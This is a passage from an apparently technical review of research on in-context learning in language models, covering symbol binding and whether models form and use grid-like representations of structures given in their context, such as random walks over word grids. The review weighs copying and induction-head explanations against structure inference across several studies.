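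Closure-based cancellation works by elimination. The model keeps track of the letters that belong to the group and removes those that already appear as answers in the same row or column of the table:

$$\{a, b, c\} \setminus \{a, c\} = \{b\}.$$

On sequences built to test this, accuracy was 97% with 50 facts, though it fell to 76% with 200.

The model was much worse at using associativity, which requires chaining several facts together. It scored about 60% with 50 facts and 40% with 200. Associativity, unlike commutativity, is part of the definition of a group, so the model had learned useful shortcuts more than what a group is. Training did little to encourage the use of associativity, because when copying was impossible, recognising the identity and cancelling could together solve about two-thirds of the queries, and associativity only another 17%.

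Results on structures that are not groups fit this account fairly well. In a quasigroup, each element appears once in every row and column of the table, as in a sudoku, but the other group laws need not hold. The model got at most about half of the unseen quasigroup products right, but it got all of those that could be worked out by cancellation. It scored near zero on magmas, whose tables can contain anything, but no learner could do better than guess on those. Its success on semigroups is harder to explain. Associativity is the only law a semigroup must obey, and the model handled that law worst, so the semigroups in the test presumably had other regularities.

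### Training on a stream of grammars

An earlier experiment, which used something closer to language, was a reply to a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that neural networks don't explain why such abilities come together. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer on 100,000 short learning problems, each with its own invented grammar.

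The grammars translate nonsense words into coloured circles. In one grammar, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one, "fep" turns the circle before it into three, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. "Dax fep kiki lug" therefore means blue, red, red, red. The examples show another word, "zup", only by itself with its colour, and the network then has to use it in combinations. The words and rules change with every problem, so the network can't store them in its weights and has to learn to infer them from the examples. Learning to learn in this way is called meta-learning.

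The network from the most systematic of ten training runs got every query right when it gave its best answer. The 25 people who took the same test were right 80.7% of the time. On a standard test of whether a network can use "jump" in new combinations after a single example, meta-learning cut the error rate from 99% to 0.22%. But it was 100% when the answers were longer than those in training or the sentences had new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network can answer queries that differ from the examples in a problem, but only if it has practised on that kind of problem.

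Critics think even this is too generous. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation problems reused a combination of rules from training, if one ignores which nonsense word stood for which rule. They also found problems on which the network did badly. It got the worst one right only 41% of the time, partly because it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, report that the network struggles with rules even slightly outside its narrow training range, which included "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". But Lake and Baroni say their best run worked out some rules it had never trained on, so the dispute is partly about how far new rules can differ from familiar ones.

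The overlap that Woydt and colleagues found seriously weakens the claim that the network discovers new rules. It matters less for variable binding (attaching a symbol to a value or role for one context), because a network that has seen a combination of rules before still has to infer from the examples which word now stands for which rule.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that perfect behaviour would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why these abilities have to go together. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of the human mind, but it is less relevant to what a model can do with a prompt.

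### A transformer built by hand

It may seem odd that a network which only mixes lists of numbers could handle variables at all. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, show one way by designing such a network themselves. Its task is to fill in templates. The prompt might turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then give "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The correct continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The template behind both is

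$$x \text{ was } V \text{ by } y \;\to\; V(y, x),$$

where each variable can hold a phrase of any length. Smolensky and colleagues also use templates made of random symbols, so that knowledge of English can't supply the answer.

In Smolensky and colleagues' network, the numbers at each position are divided into labelled slots. One slot might hold the word itself and another its role in the template. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and returns a value from wherever they match. The network uses this as an if-then rule, with the match as the condition and the returned value as the action. This lets it record that "a small black cat" has the role that "a compiler" had in the example, and copy the phrase to the corresponding place.

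They stress that they have shown what a transformer can compute, not that training would produce it. Their network also attends to exactly one position at a time, whereas ordinary transformers spread their attention over many. In the models of Todd and colleagues, training did produce some binding, but the mechanism is messier and includes a head that copies reversed facts whether or not they are true.

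### What carries over to web text

Todd and colleagues' algebra model, like Lake and Baroni's model, had to bind symbols to meanings in every training sequence and had hardly any other way to reduce its error. Each sequence assigned the symbols afresh but posed the same kind of task. The algebra model's weights held the group shortcuts, and the context supplied only the letters they applied to. This refutes the claim that in-context learning can only retrieve stored associations, since the weights did not store the fact that b was the identity. It doesn't show that a model can learn the laws themselves from its context.

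A model trained on web text may not bind symbols equally well. Web text contains many examples of symbols being defined in context. Algebra problems begin with "let x be the number of apples", programs define variables, and contracts say who "the Tenant" is. But most words keep their usual meaning from one document to the next, so a model can predict most text well by relying on the meanings it has stored. Tests are needed to show whether it also learns to bind arbitrary symbols reliably.

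Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested Pythia, a family of openly documented base models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and several of Meta's Llama models. Many of their prompts were strings of random tokens, which are very unlikely to have appeared in the training data. In the simplest test, a random pattern appears, some filler follows, and then the pattern starts again and the model must complete it. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights completed ten-token patterns correctly more than 98% of the time.

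Small changes made the task much harder. When Niu and colleagues inserted ten random filler tokens into each occurrence of the pattern, different each time, the largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another test, the examples showed that the answer was always the word at a certain position in a list of four. The same model scored 90.1% when the answer was the last word but only 22.4% when it was the second, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. The model evidently does not treat position as a variable, as a computer program would.

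Accuracy on plain copying also fell as the tokens became rarer, although Catherine Olsson and colleagues had claimed in 2022 that models complete such patterns whatever the tokens are. The correlation between accuracy and a rough measure of rarity was about −0.7. Rarity may not fully explain the drop, because accuracy was higher on ordinary whole words than on even the most common range of tokens, which includes fragments of words.

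Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm. They doubt that scale will change this, because the gap between common and rare tokens was similar in all the larger Pythia models. Their results give some reason to question this view for the harder set-ups. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer base model, scored 93.7% on the patterns with filler, 23 points higher than the largest Pythia, which has more weights. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.0%, so in this case post-training was associated with worse binding.

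In all of these random-token tests, the model has to find something in the context and copy or label it. None of the tests requires it to deduce a fact, such as $ac = b$, that follows from the relations between symbols but isn't stated in the prompt.

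## Whether a model's internal representations take on structure given in the context

A model that completes a pattern correctly may have inferred the structure behind it or may only have copied, and the answers often look the same either way. Several researchers have therefore examined the internal representations of large models as they process text with an invented structure. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and the token's representation at each layer is a list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model in most of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each representation. A word enters the first layer as its embedding, but in later layers its representation also depends on the preceding text, so it could come to reflect a role that the word has only in that context.

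### Sixteen words on a grid

Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk starts at one word and moves at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right. The model is given only the sequence of visited words, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", for up to 1,400 tokens. To predict the next word well, it has to assign more probability to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

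For each word, they averaged the representations from its recent appearances, which gave 16 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They then plotted the points along their first two principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. After 1,400 tokens, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid, with each word close to its neighbours. The plot was somewhat stretched in the middle, where the walk passes most often.

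Similar pictures appeared with a hexagonal grid and with a ring of ten words, for which the model was given random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as one might expect of two fruits. Around layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, matching their positions in the context. Four other models gave similar results, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't limited to base models.

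Since a flat picture of 4,096 dimensions can mislead, Park and colleagues also measured the fit between the representations and the graph (the words and the links between them). Their measure was the Dirichlet energy,

$$E_G(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average representation of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. It would also be zero if every word had the same representation, so they repeated the measurement after rescaling the representations to rule this out. The results were noisier but similar.

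Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. If "car" has the neighbours "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy at that step is 0.8. Accuracy rose slowly until the context passed a certain length, then much faster. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast rise. They infer that the model first learns the structure correctly and can then make valid predictions.

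Larger graphs needed more context to reach the turning point, and the amount grew as a power of the number of words in the graph. The paper suggests a comparison with percolation, in which adding links at random suddenly joins most of a network into one cluster, but describes the analogy as loose.

They also considered whether the model was merely copying. As a baseline, they imagined a model that succeeds as soon as it has seen the relevant word once. With $n$ words drawn at random, the probability of having seen a given word after $l$ draws is

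$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l},$$

or about 64% for 50 words and 50 draws. Neither this curve nor one that required two sightings matched Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25. This is weak evidence against copying, because both curves assume perfect recall. On the hexagonal grids, Llama generally did worse than the baseline, which is what one would expect from a model that copies imperfectly.

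### The days of the week in a new order

The 16 words had no obvious relation to one another, so the model had few learned associations that could conflict with the structure given in the context. By contrast, earlier research had found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbouring days from it.

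At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed calendar order. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where the energy fell as the context grew. The model's predictions changed more completely. They followed calendar order at first, stopped after a few examples, and followed the new order after many more.

The context therefore added a second arrangement and left the first in place. The arrangement that guided the predictions accounted for less of the variation than the other, so a researcher who plotted only the first two components would have missed it.

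### Recalling pairs and mixing neighbours

Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation of the grid in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blogpost track. The post argues that the model solves the task by recalling which word followed which, and that the picture of the grid is a by-product.

An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. Suppose the walk has gone from "apple" to "bird". At "bird", a previous-token head copies in information about the word before it, so the representation of "bird" records that it came after "apple". When "apple" comes up again, an induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "bird". Because the walk moves only between neighbours, every word predicted this way is a valid answer. With enough context, each word will have appeared with several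 successors, and the circuit can spread probability among them.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made these heads well known. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues note in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026) that the heads emerge during training just as the model's error drops sharply, and many people have cited this timing as evidence that the heads underlie in-context learning in general.

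Arditi repeated the grid experiment and then switched off selected heads by setting their outputs to zero. These came from a ranking of all 1,024 heads in the model by how strongly they behaved like each type on repeated random sequences.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the grid, roughly |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
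| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing 32 previous-token heads eliminated most of the ability, since spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.19. Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but still rose with more context, whereas it stopped rising without the previous-token heads.

The grid remained visible without the top 32 induction heads but lost its shape without the top 32 previous-token heads. Without the induction heads, the model predicted badly even though it still represented the grid well, so that alone isn't enough for good predictions.

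Arditi thinks that previous-token heads draw the map by accident. Each time "bird" appears, such a head mixes in some of the representation of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, "bird" becomes a blend of itself and its neighbours. To test this, he gave each of the 16 words a random vector and applied a single round of mixing,

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

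where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The random vectors showed no structure, but the mixed ones formed a clear grid. Individual representations in Llama also fit the idea. At places where "math" followed "plane", for example, the representation tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

A ring of ten words shows why this works. The following is an illustration with idealised vectors, not a measurement of any model. Let each word have a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The squared distance between any two words is then 2, and the vectors contain no trace of the ring. Now add half of each neighbour:

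$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac12 e_{i-1} + \tfrac12 e_{i+1}.$$

For two adjacent words the difference is

$$\tilde e_1 - \tilde e_2 = \tfrac12 e_0 + \tfrac12 e_1 - \tfrac12 e_2 - \tfrac12 e_3,$$

which has a squared length of $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$. Words two steps apart have one neighbour in common, and their squared distance is 2.5. Words three or more steps apart have nothing in common, and theirs is 3. The Dirichlet energy falls from 40 to 20. Before mixing, any two principal components hold about 22% of the variation. Afterwards the first two hold about 60% and place the ten words on a circle in the right order.

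The vectors in this example contain no information about words beyond their immediate neighbours. In the full space, a word three steps away is as far as one five steps away. The opposite side of the ring looks farthest only because the vectors have been reduced to two dimensions. A plot can therefore show the whole ring even when each vector contains only local information.

Park and colleagues proved that if representations minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two components must match the spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing a graph. The components they measured matched it closely for the grid and the ring (cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.95) and less closely for the hexagonal grid (about 0.75). But the mixed vectors in the ring-of-ten example match it exactly, so we can't use a close match to distinguish a model that optimises a map from one that blends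 neighbours.

Arditi admits several gaps in his explanation. Real attention heads transform what they copy instead of just adding it, and a model has many heads and layers, while the calculation has one step. Previous-token heads also work from the start of the text, so mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many tokens. He tested only the four-by-four grid task, which a model can solve just by recalling pairs. It is still unclear whether mixing also explains the weekday result.

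### Reading a structure and changing it

If a researcher can recover the grid from a model's representations, then they contain information about the grid in a form simple enough for the method to find, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. To learn whether the structure affects the model's predictions, researchers have to change it in the representations and see whether the predictions change as expected. They also need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can spoil a prediction.

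Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. They gave Google's Gemma 3 base models few-shot prompts for 14 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms, with each example written as a question and an answer. Simple linear decoders could identify which task the model was doing from its representations at tokens throughout the prompt.

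Li and colleagues intervened by copying the representation of one token from a few-shot prompt over the same kind of token in a prompt without examples. When the token was the colon just before the answer, the model often did the task as if it had read the examples. Most other formatting tokens did not reliably have this effect, although decoders could identify the task from them too. Li and colleagues call the widespread task information "inert" and the transferable kind "just-in-time".

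"Inert" may be too strong. The test changes one token at a time, and several tokens together might still matter, so a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Two counting tasks suggest that changing one token may not be enough. Examples helped the models count, but even with 32 examples, transferring the colon's representation recovered less than half of the accuracy the examples gave. Li and colleagues suspect that these tasks require the model to keep track of something as it reads, which a single representation may not capture.

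### Interventions on the grid

Park and colleagues also ran a small intervention, in which they changed the first two principal components of the last word's representation to those of another word on the graph. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random change. When they changed three components, the figure was 68% on the grid and 77% on the ring. They call the method rudimentary and the causal link strong but incomplete.

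In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the map instead of moving a word on it. Removing the three dimensions that held most of the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions left it almost unchanged at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 of the previous-token heads that Arditi had identified reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the map as well reduced it to 20%, close to guessing. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help the model predict.

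Both results are evidence that the map has some effect, but they are weaker evidence about whether its shape matters. The directions that separate "bird" from "sand" on the map also help to identify the current word, and an induction circuit uses the current word's identity to find its earlier appearances. Moving or removing a word's position would therefore disrupt pure copying too. Neither experiment changed which words lie close together while leaving each word recognisable, which would be a sharper test. Ransome also used only ten walks over a single arrangement of the words.

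Another finding in the same post supports the mixing account. When Ransome kept the words but shuffled their places on the grid, the map appeared in a mostly different set of dimensions. A model with a general-purpose space for maps would presumably reuse the same dimensions, whereas mixing depends on which words are neighbours.

The most elaborate intervention pitted two graphs against each other. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared contexts from a four-by-four grid with contexts from a ring of 16 words. They made 200 pairs of contexts, one from each graph, that ended on the same word. To measure which graph the model was following, they took the average score of that word's neighbours on one graph and subtracted the average score of its neighbours on the other. Call this difference $\Delta$. They then copied the last word's representation from one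 context (the clean one) into the other (the corrupt one), a technique called activation patching, and calculated

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

The result is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the model switches fully to the clean context's graph. It was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

The last of these numbers is weak evidence, because by layer 30 of 32 the final word's representation has almost become the prediction. Replacing it therefore replaces the prediction, however the model arrived at it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues give more importance to the result for neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the corrupt context. The patch raised the predictions for these as well, though only in late layers. But the patched-in representation came from the clean context,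 which was 1,400 tokens long and very probably contained those pairs, so a model that only recalls pairs would pass the same test.

Their steering experiment is more convincing. They subtracted the average representation in 1,000 ring contexts from the average in 1,000 grid contexts, and added a multiple of the difference to the representation of the last word in new ring contexts. At the largest multiple, this moved the model's preference about 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of equal length moved it 2%, and a vector computed with shuffled labels had almost no effect. Some direction in the representations therefore encodes which kind of graph the context describes, and the model's predictions depend on it. The same vector had little effect on the model's preference for neighbours that the context had never shown next to the last word, which suggests that most detail about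 particular links is stored elsewhere.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also combined stretches of both walks in one context and reported that the model represented both graphs at once, in separate dimensions. They argue that a circuit counting pairs would have blended the two. They did not run the mixing calculation on such contexts, so it is unknown how separate the graphs would look under mixing alone. By their definition, more structure should mean lower energy, but the ring's energy rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones.

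They also note that the model needed more context to settle on the grid than on the ring, and they interpret this as a bias towards simpler structures, which a copying circuit would lack. But a word on the grid has up to four neighbours and a word on the ring only two, so a copying circuit would also need a longer walk before all of them had appeared. They conclude that the model both copies and infers structure. The evidence for copying is much stronger, because removing the copying heads destroys most of the ability.

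### Links that the context never showed

Grid walks are a poor way to separate the two accounts, because a model can do well on them just by recalling pairs. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a version in which recalling pairs isn't enough. They used Gemma-2-27B, a larger base model from Google, and a grid of 16 places. Each place stood for a category, such as food or animals, and had four words. At each step of the walk, the model saw one word chosen at random from the current category.

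They then left certain pairs out of the context. Suppose food is next to animals and the walk includes "bread" followed by "dog" and "apple" followed by "cat", but never "apple" followed by "dog". A circuit that recalls exact pairs provides no basis for predicting "dog" after "apple". But after a long context, the model separated valid next words from invalid ones on these omitted links far better than it did early in the context.

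This is the best evidence in the graph experiments that a model goes beyond the pairs it has read, though it adds fairly little. The words in each category were similar in meaning, so the model had already learned in training that dogs are like cats. Having read "cat" after "apple", it could recall that pair and also raise the probability of words similar to "cat". The model therefore needed the context only for the links between categories, because its weights already held the categories. A stricter test would group words at random, so that the model could learn which ones belonged together only from the walk.

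In another test on an ordinary grid of 36 words, Hosseini and colleagues gave the model five-word walks that it had not read before. Showing one of these walks once near the start of the context made almost no difference, which they take as a sign that the model doesn't rely on copying alone. But they excluded only repeated runs of four or more words, so each single step could have occurred many times elsewhere in the walk. One more occurrence would then add little to what an induction circuit could copy.

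### Structure that the context brings out

The grid is new to the model, but its causal role is uncertain. A study of a more ordinary task gives clearer causal evidence. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 70B descriptions and asked for the word each described, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The prompt contained between one and 48 solved examples. The model was right 75% of the time with one example and 88% with 24.

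From about the middle of the model's 80 layers onwards, the representations of the different concepts kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another. Xu and colleagues isolated the dimensions that carried this arrangement, which they call a conceptual subspace. With more examples in the prompt, the arrangement varied less from one set of examples to another.

They then intervened on it in several ways. First they corrupted part of the prompt, such as the descriptions in the examples, and restored only the subspace from a run on the intact prompt. If $P$ picks out the part of a representation $h$ inside the subspace, the repaired representation is

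$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupt}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

At layer 40, this recovered 91% of the log-probability the right answer lost when they corrupted the descriptions, and 88% when they corrupted the answers in the examples. When they corrupted the final question, the best layer recovered 98%. Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less.

Keeping only the subspace left performance almost unchanged in most layers. Removing it lowered performance, but the model could still do part of the task, and the drop was smaller with more examples. The subspace therefore contains enough information for the task, but the model can also use information outside it.

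The last intervention comes closest to testing how the concepts are arranged. Xu and colleagues took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace under another set, and added it there. This shifted the prediction strongly from the first concept to the second, nearly as much as using a difference from the same set did. They had learned the rotation from other concepts, so it could only have worked if the concepts were related to one another in similar ways under both sets of examples.

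None of this shows a model building something that its training lacked. The concepts were 1,854 everyday objects, such as a moon, that the model had already learned about in training. The examples specified what to do with a description, and the relations between concepts probably came from the model's weights. In the terms of Pan and colleagues, this looks closer to task recognition than to task learning. Xu and colleagues also found weaker effects in smaller models, so the grid results for Llama-3.1-8B may understate what larger models do.

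### Different tasks leave different traces

It would be convenient if learning from context always changed representations in the same way, because researchers could then look for one signature. Hosseini and colleagues tested a candidate. If $x_k$ is the representation of the $k$-th token at some layer, the step to the next token is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the path bends at that point by the angle

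$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right).$$

An angle of zero means the path continues straight. Straighter paths might make the next token easier to predict, since the model could continue the line. In the middle layers, ordinary prose followed straighter paths than the same words in shuffled order. Paths through the grid also became straighter as the context grew, and this straightening correlated strongly with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours (a correlation of 0.99, though over only five context lengths).

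Few-shot prompts did not follow this pattern. In a task asking for the capitals of countries, the path through the question became less straight after the first example. The path through the line break and "A:" before each answer became steadily straighter, while the path through the answer did not change. On riddles, the path through the answer was less straight with eight examples than with none. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different tasks.

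They made no interventions and tested only one family of models, so the straight paths could be a by-product, like the map. A different measure can also detect structure that this one misses. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong et al., 2026) studied tasks that depend on a hidden number and found a few dimensions in which the representations are arranged by that number.

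The examples could also have affected the representations without changing the path through the answer. The path did become straighter over "A:", which ends in the colon before the answer, and Li and colleagues could transfer a whole task from that same token. The path there may have straightened only because the formatting was so predictable, as Hosseini and colleagues suggest, but the colon also carried the information that the model needed to answer.

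## Whether models can use the structure they represent

A person who had worked out a grid of words from a random walk could not only continue the walk but also name the word two places below "apple", or say how many steps separate "bird" from "sand". The interventions on Llama-3.1-8B, such as Ransome's removal of the map, measured only how well the model continued the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use such a map for a different task.

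They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it does not, even if a researcher can decode it. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts unlike the one that produced it. (Li and colleagues used "inert" more narrowly, for task information at a single token.) Semantic structure needs something like flexible deployability, because a map that only helps with the next step of a walk supports very few inferences.

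Lepori and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models whose weights are public: Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion weights) and OLMo 2, with 13 billion. The models read random walks on grids of 16 or 25 words, or random pairs of neighbours from lines of 16 or 25 words. Besides the Dirichlet energy, Lepori and colleagues measured the distance correlation,

$$D_C = \mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert_2,\ \lVert G_i - G_j\rVert_1\big),$$

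where $h_i$ is the average representation of word $i$ and $G_i$ is its position. The second distance counts steps along the grid. The correlation is high when words that are far apart on the grid also have very different representations, so it covers all pairs of words and not only neighbours. With enough context the models generally formed the map, although OLMo 2's map of the 16-word line appeared early and later collapsed.

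### A walk in the user's message

The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared in the conversation. In the prefilled condition, Lepori and colleagues put the walk in the model's own reply, as if the model had begun writing it, and the model continued from there. In the instruction condition, they put the walk in the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word. They used the walk length that gave each model its clearest map, and tested 1,000 assignments of words to positions.

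The models reliably chose a valid next word in the prefilled condition but did poorly in the instruction condition. Map quality doesn't explain the gap, because both measures of it were about equal in the two conditions and slightly favored the instruction condition where they differed. Longer walks did not close the gap. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations were largely inert once the model had to wait before using them.

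The copying account of the grid gives a more specific explanation. In the prefilled condition, the last token is the current word of the walk, so an induction circuit can look up what followed that word earlier. In the instruction condition, the last token is one of the formatting markers between the walk and the reply, so the circuit would look up what followed that marker, which doesn't help predict the next word of the walk. On this account, the map contributed little in either condition, and the model succeeded in the prefilled condition by recalling pairs. Lepori and colleagues did not test this by switching off attention heads.

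The prefilled condition is close to raw completion, while the instruction condition is how people normally use these models. A tester who used only the chat format would have underestimated how well the models can continue a walk.

### Finding a map and applying a rule to it

The second experiment introduced a task called adaptive world modeling. In a prompt that never mentions a grid, the model reads a walk, then a few examples of a rule that takes each word to the word at another position on the map, and finally a word to which it must apply the rule. The rule might be "two steps down", or $s_{i,j} \to s_{i+2,j}$, where $s_{i,j}$ is the word in row $i$ and column $j$.

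Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, adapted the task to the names of fruit and vegetables, with a rule of two steps to the right. One of their items uses this grid, which the model doesn't see:

$$\begin{array}{llll}
\text{prune} & \text{pear} & \text{apple} & \text{berry}\\
\text{lime} & \text{tomato} & \text{cucumber} & \text{date}\\
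\text{banana} & \text{grape} & \text{mango} & \text{avocado}\\
\text{pineapple} & \text{raspberry} & \text{strawberry} & \text{olive}
\end{array}$$

The walk begins "avocado, mango, strawberry, raspberry, pineapple, banana, grape". Six example mappings follow, including lime to cucumber, pear to berry and banana to mango. The model must then map prune to a word.

The walk shows that prune has two neighbours, pear and lime, so two steps from prune can lead to apple (through pear), banana (through lime) or tomato (through either). The examples show which is right, because they pair lime with cucumber, which is reached through tomato. The rule therefore moves from lime towards tomato. Prune, pear, tomato and lime form a square in which the side from prune to pear is parallel to the side from lime to tomato, so the rule must move from prune to pear and then to apple.

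A model could also reach the answer by shortcuts. No word appears twice in the examples, and together with prune they use 13 of the 16 words, leaving apple, raspberry and olive. A model that picked one of these at random would be right a third of the time without using the walk. Only apple is close to prune in the walk, so a model that combined elimination with rough information about which words occur near each other could solve the item without a map.

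### Scores near the guessing rate

Lepori and colleagues tested the four open models on one-step and two-step rules. On the 25-word grid, they also tested a rule that moved two steps along one axis and one step along the other. Prompts usually held ten examples, but those for the two-step rule on the 16-word grid held six because only eight pairs fit that rule. They used the prefilled format for every prompt because it had worked better in the first experiment, and they again used 1,000 word assignments.

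All four models struggled. Their best results on grids were around 40%, on the 16-word grid with the one-step and two-step rules.

For one-step rules, Lepori and colleagues calculated what a model would score by naming any word that had appeared next to the query word in the walk. On the 16-word grid, 12 words have another word below them. Two of these have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so the guesser is right with probability

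$$\frac{1}{12}\left(2\cdot\tfrac12 + 6\cdot\tfrac13 + 4\cdot\tfrac14\right) = \frac13 .$$

Naming a neighbour at random would score 31.2% on the 25-word grid, 53.3% on the shorter line and 52.1% on the longer one. A score of 40% on the one-step rule for the grid is therefore only slightly better than that baseline, and lower than a guesser could get by also skipping words that had already served as answers.

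They give no such baseline for the two-step rules, but the elimination in the fruit item also works on their 16-word grid, which has the same eight pairs and six examples. A model that ignores the walk would therefore score 33%, rather than the 1 in 16 it would get by choosing any word on the grid, so the 40% on the two-step rule is even weaker than it looks.

A model could have the map and still fail because it can't work out the rule from a few examples. To test this, Lepori and colleagues stated the map explicitly by listing each word's coordinates, and kept the examples of the rule. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models passed 75% on the 16-word grid. So working out the rule was not the main obstacle, at least for those models. However, the control also makes the task easier in a second way, because written coordinates turn "two steps down" into adding two to a number.

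Lepori and colleagues then looked at the representations of words in the examples. A model that used its map to interpret "lime to cucumber" would presumably represent the two words there by their places on the grid. But the representations reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. One would also expect this if the map comes from attention heads that mix in the previous word, because the previous word in the examples is usually a label or a separator instead of a neighbour on the grid.

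This comparison shows that the map fades, but it doesn't measure whether the model used what was left. Lepori and colleagues define a representation as inert only if it has no causal role, but they did not intervene on the map to test for one. Their evidence for inertness is that the models failed even though the map was there.

### Reasoning models on lines and grids

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering could list each word's neighbours, draw the grid in text and count the steps, without relying on a map in their hidden representations. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with walks of 1,500 tokens or 1,500 pairs of neighbours.

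Most of these models, though not Gemini 2.5 Flash, did well on the simpler task of continuing a walk given in the user's message, especially on grids. Adaptive world modeling was harder. Some of the models did moderately well with one-step and two-step rules on lines, clearly better than the open models, but accuracy fell sharply on grids.

When Lepori and colleagues stated the map outright, both Gemini models scored at or near 100%. The models could therefore learn and apply the rule, but they lacked a usable map when it wasn't stated. Lepori and colleagues also asked the models to describe the structure behind 1,000 walks on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the descriptions and accepted any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the words were in the wrong places. Even by this lenient standard, the results were good but not perfect.

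The stated map is probably closer to how people use language models than the walk is. Someone who wants a model to reason about an unfamiliar system will normally describe how its parts are related, rather than expect the model to infer the relations from a list of 1,500 words. On grids, the reasoning models failed to discover a structure and then use it. This failure is therefore not evidence that they can't use a new structure when the context describes it.

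Lepori and colleagues tested whether the reasoning chains produced whatever success the two Gemini models had. They could switch reasoning off in Flash but could only cut it to 128 tokens in Pro. Pro generally got worse at both tasks. Flash's results were mixed, but in many cases it improved sharply, most of all when it had to continue sequences from lines. The researchers speculate that without reasoning, Flash falls back on its internal representations, which may be more reliable here than its written reasoning. Flash could also have made errors in its written reasoning, for instance by treating a list of random pairs as a puzzle with a hidden answer.

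### An odd request

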